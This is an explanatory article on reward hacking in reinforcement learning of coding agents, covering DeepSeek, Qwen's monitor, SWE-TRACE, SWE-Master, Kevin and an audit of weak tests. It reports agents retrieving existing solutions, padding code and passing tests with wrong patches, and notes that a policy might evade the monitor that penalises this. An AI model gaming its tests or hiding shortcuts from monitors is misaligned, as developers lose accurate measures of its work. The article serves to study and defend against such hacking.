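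Code avoids some of DeepSeek's objections to step-level rewards, because each line is a ready-made step and tests can label prefixes without human help, if noisily. The objection that learned step-level rewards inevitably lead to hacking applies fully to code, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek cites Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, which scored whole responses, rather than a run of its own. It did find a risk of hacking with another learned reward, the human-preference models that scored answers to general questions in the last stage of training. DeepSeek used these models for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

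DeepSeek's warning carries more weight because its runs were long. R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, about 35 times as many as Dai and colleagues' first Qwen run. PURE's scorer-only run failed at step 270. The amount of training per step differs between projects, but a scorer that works for 300 updates could still fail in a run this long. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point. With these replacements, a policy could keep moving further from the data that a frozen line scorer was trained on.

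*DeepSeek-R1* describes process reward models as good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but reports that their benefit in reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

### What DeepSeek did next

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek continued to favour tests and rules for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it dropped reward models that output only a number. The policy now judges answers against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but the judge has the same weights as the policy, so it will probably overlook some of the policy's mistakes.

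DeepSeek's V4 models learn from a dense signal, which comes from specialist models rather than a step scorer. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trains a single student model on text the student writes, reducing the KL divergence between the student's token probabilities and those of the relevant specialist.

This gives feedback at every token without a score that accumulates across tokens. The student does best by matching the specialist exactly, which brings the divergence to zero, so padding gains nothing unless the specialist also pads. But if the specialist learned to game its tests during its own training, the student will learn to do the same.

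By September 2026, DeepSeek was focusing on its training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new post-training algorithm and credits essentially all of the gains to better training data and environments. Several agents attempt each new coding task, and a separate agent then inspects the task and the attempts for faults, including ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Neither report's outline of post-training brings back process reward models.

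### Passing the tests by illegitimate means

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba, reports that rewarding a model only for passing tests led to extensive hacking. It is unusual among developers' reports because it compares training with and without a remedy. The policy, a version of Qwen-Turbo, worked as an agent that fixed bugs in real software over many actions. It earned its reward when the final patch passed the tests, which could not show how the agent had arrived at the patch.

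The team had already closed known gaps in the training environments, but in 4.3% of the runs it reviewed, the agent still retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, so training would tend to reinforce the shortcut.

The remedy was a monitor that checks the record of each run against a list of suspicious patterns and applies a token-level penalty when it finds a match. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent examines recent runs, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new recurring shortcut to the list. The table gives averages over three software-bug benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the other two.

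| Share of all runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Without the monitor, about 42% of the passing patches came from runs with suspicious behaviour. The unmonitored policy would look almost 8 points better if judged only by its pass rate. Late in its training, the share of clean passes fell sharply, while the pass rate could stay high. This is over-optimisation in which the tests themselves are the proxy, and a plot of line scores against pass rates would not show it.

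The same monitor set the penalties and produced these figures, so a policy that learned to evade it would also appear not to hack the reward. The regular reviews make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

Like Clip, a token-level penalty of this kind can only lower the total reward, so padding doesn't increase it. The policy can avoid the penalty only by dropping the behaviour or hiding it.

The Qwen team also saw padding when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that rated pages from screenshots or source code gave higher scores to longer code, and the policies learned to write increasingly long code. A third judge scored recordings of software clicking and typing on each page. Training with that judge gave better test scores, and code length stayed stable. These judges scored whole pages, but the exploit is the same one Dai and colleagues saw with line scores.

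The team chose not to train a reward model on user feedback, because it expected a stronger policy to exploit differences between the model's scores and what users want. Instead, it used a language model to label parts of 125,528 recorded coding sessions according to how the users had replied, then trained the policy directly on those labels. This method uses feedback on individual parts of a session without giving the policy a reward model to exploit, although Rafailov and colleagues found that direct methods can also over-optimise.

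### Process feedback as a single score

Other developers do train coding agents on learned process feedback. Researchers at the phone maker vivo promise feedback on intermediate steps in the abstract of their paper, but their training method scores each attempt only once, after it has finished. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, have a model write a rubric for each bug, which can cover the files that should matter, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. A learned scorer then gives the attempt a rating s between 0 and 1. The reward is

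(1 − γ)s if the patch fails its tests, and

γ + (1 − γ)s if it passes,

where γ lies between ½ and 1. If γ were 0.75, a failing attempt could earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.75. No rating can therefore lift a failure above a pass, and extra steps cannot accumulate reward. When every attempt in a group fails, however, the rating alone ranks them, and GRPO cancels the factor 1 − γ as it does a small λ.

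Han and colleagues compared this reward with test results alone, starting from the same models. On SWE-bench Verified, the rubric raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per bug. This is only weak evidence against padding, because the rubric itself can reward short attempts. Han and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem to solve but do not measure it. A model might, for example, learn to edit the files that a rubric is likely to mention without fixing anything.

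*SWE-TRACE* uses step-level scores after training, when the scorer helps choose the agent's next action. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5% to 71.2%. DeepSeek also found such scorers useful for search.

*FLARE* (2026) goes further towards step rewards but also trains on a single number per attempt. Its reward model classifies each of an agent's steps by risk. The training software combines the step scores into one normalised reward for the attempt, adds the outcome reward, and uses one advantage for the whole attempt. A step's score therefore cannot reinforce that step separately, which limits both the guidance the scores provide and the opportunity to exploit them.

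### Keeping the test reward

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no learned scorer in its reward. A patch that the agent submits receives 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, steps or tokens before the agent submitted anything, so they received no reward, even though 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug. The training software now submits the current patch when an attempt reaches its limit, and gives a reward of 0.5 if the patch passes.

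This adjustment rewards an unfinished attempt only if its patch works, and rewards it less than an ordinary submission, so a policy cannot exploit it by padding. Training remained stable with the adjustment but collapsed when unfinished attempts were ignored. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's result on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%. Attempts also grew longer, most often taking 120 to 140 of the 150 permitted steps, which Song and colleagues attribute to more testing and debugging. Growing length therefore does not prove that a policy is padding to raise its score.

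The results do not show that one reward is better than the other. SWE-TRACE's small model beat SWE-Master's by 5.5 points, but SWE-TRACE's test-only run also beat it by 2.8 points, so about half the lead must come from other differences, such as the training data.

Song and colleagues blocked commands that could reveal a known solution, to prevent hacking. The Qwen results suggest that such blocks help but are not enough, because agents find other ways to get the solution. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also reports that agents obtained reference code directly during training.

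Hard tasks make reward hacking worse. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, explains that when a model cannot produce a correct program, hacked programs may be the only ones that earn any reward. GRPO then reinforces them strongly, because the only passing program in a group gets a large advantage whether or not it is legitimate. The developers switched to a more capable starting model and still found some hacking.

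### A line scorer anchored to faulty tests

Gating, potential-based shaping and SWE-TRACE's reward all depend on the tests to rank programs correctly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked how often tests accept a wrong patch. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, language models tried to write patches that would pass the tests but behave differently from the accepted fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, so tests that are adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

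Those models were trying to cheat and had seen part of the correct fix, so the figures show what is possible rather than what is typical. Rajan also examined 873 passing patches from an open coding model's training data, all of which differed from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong.

Completable-prefix labels can magnify this weakness, because a prefix gets a +1 if just one of its 20 continuations passes the tests. If a prefix has no correct completion, but each continuation has a 1% chance of passing the tests anyway, the prefix has an 18% chance of getting a +1. If each continuation has a 5% chance, this rises to 64%. A scorer trained on such labels would learn to favour lines that make it easier for incorrect code to pass the tests.

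Faulty tests can also reject correct programs, which matters most on the problems where a line scorer is supposed to help. When the Qwen team checked its tasks for unclear instructions and mismatched tests, it found far more faulty tasks among those the policy never solved than among those it usually solved. On some of the unsolved tasks, every attempt may fail because the tests are wrong, and no ranking of the lines will help the policy pass them legitimately.
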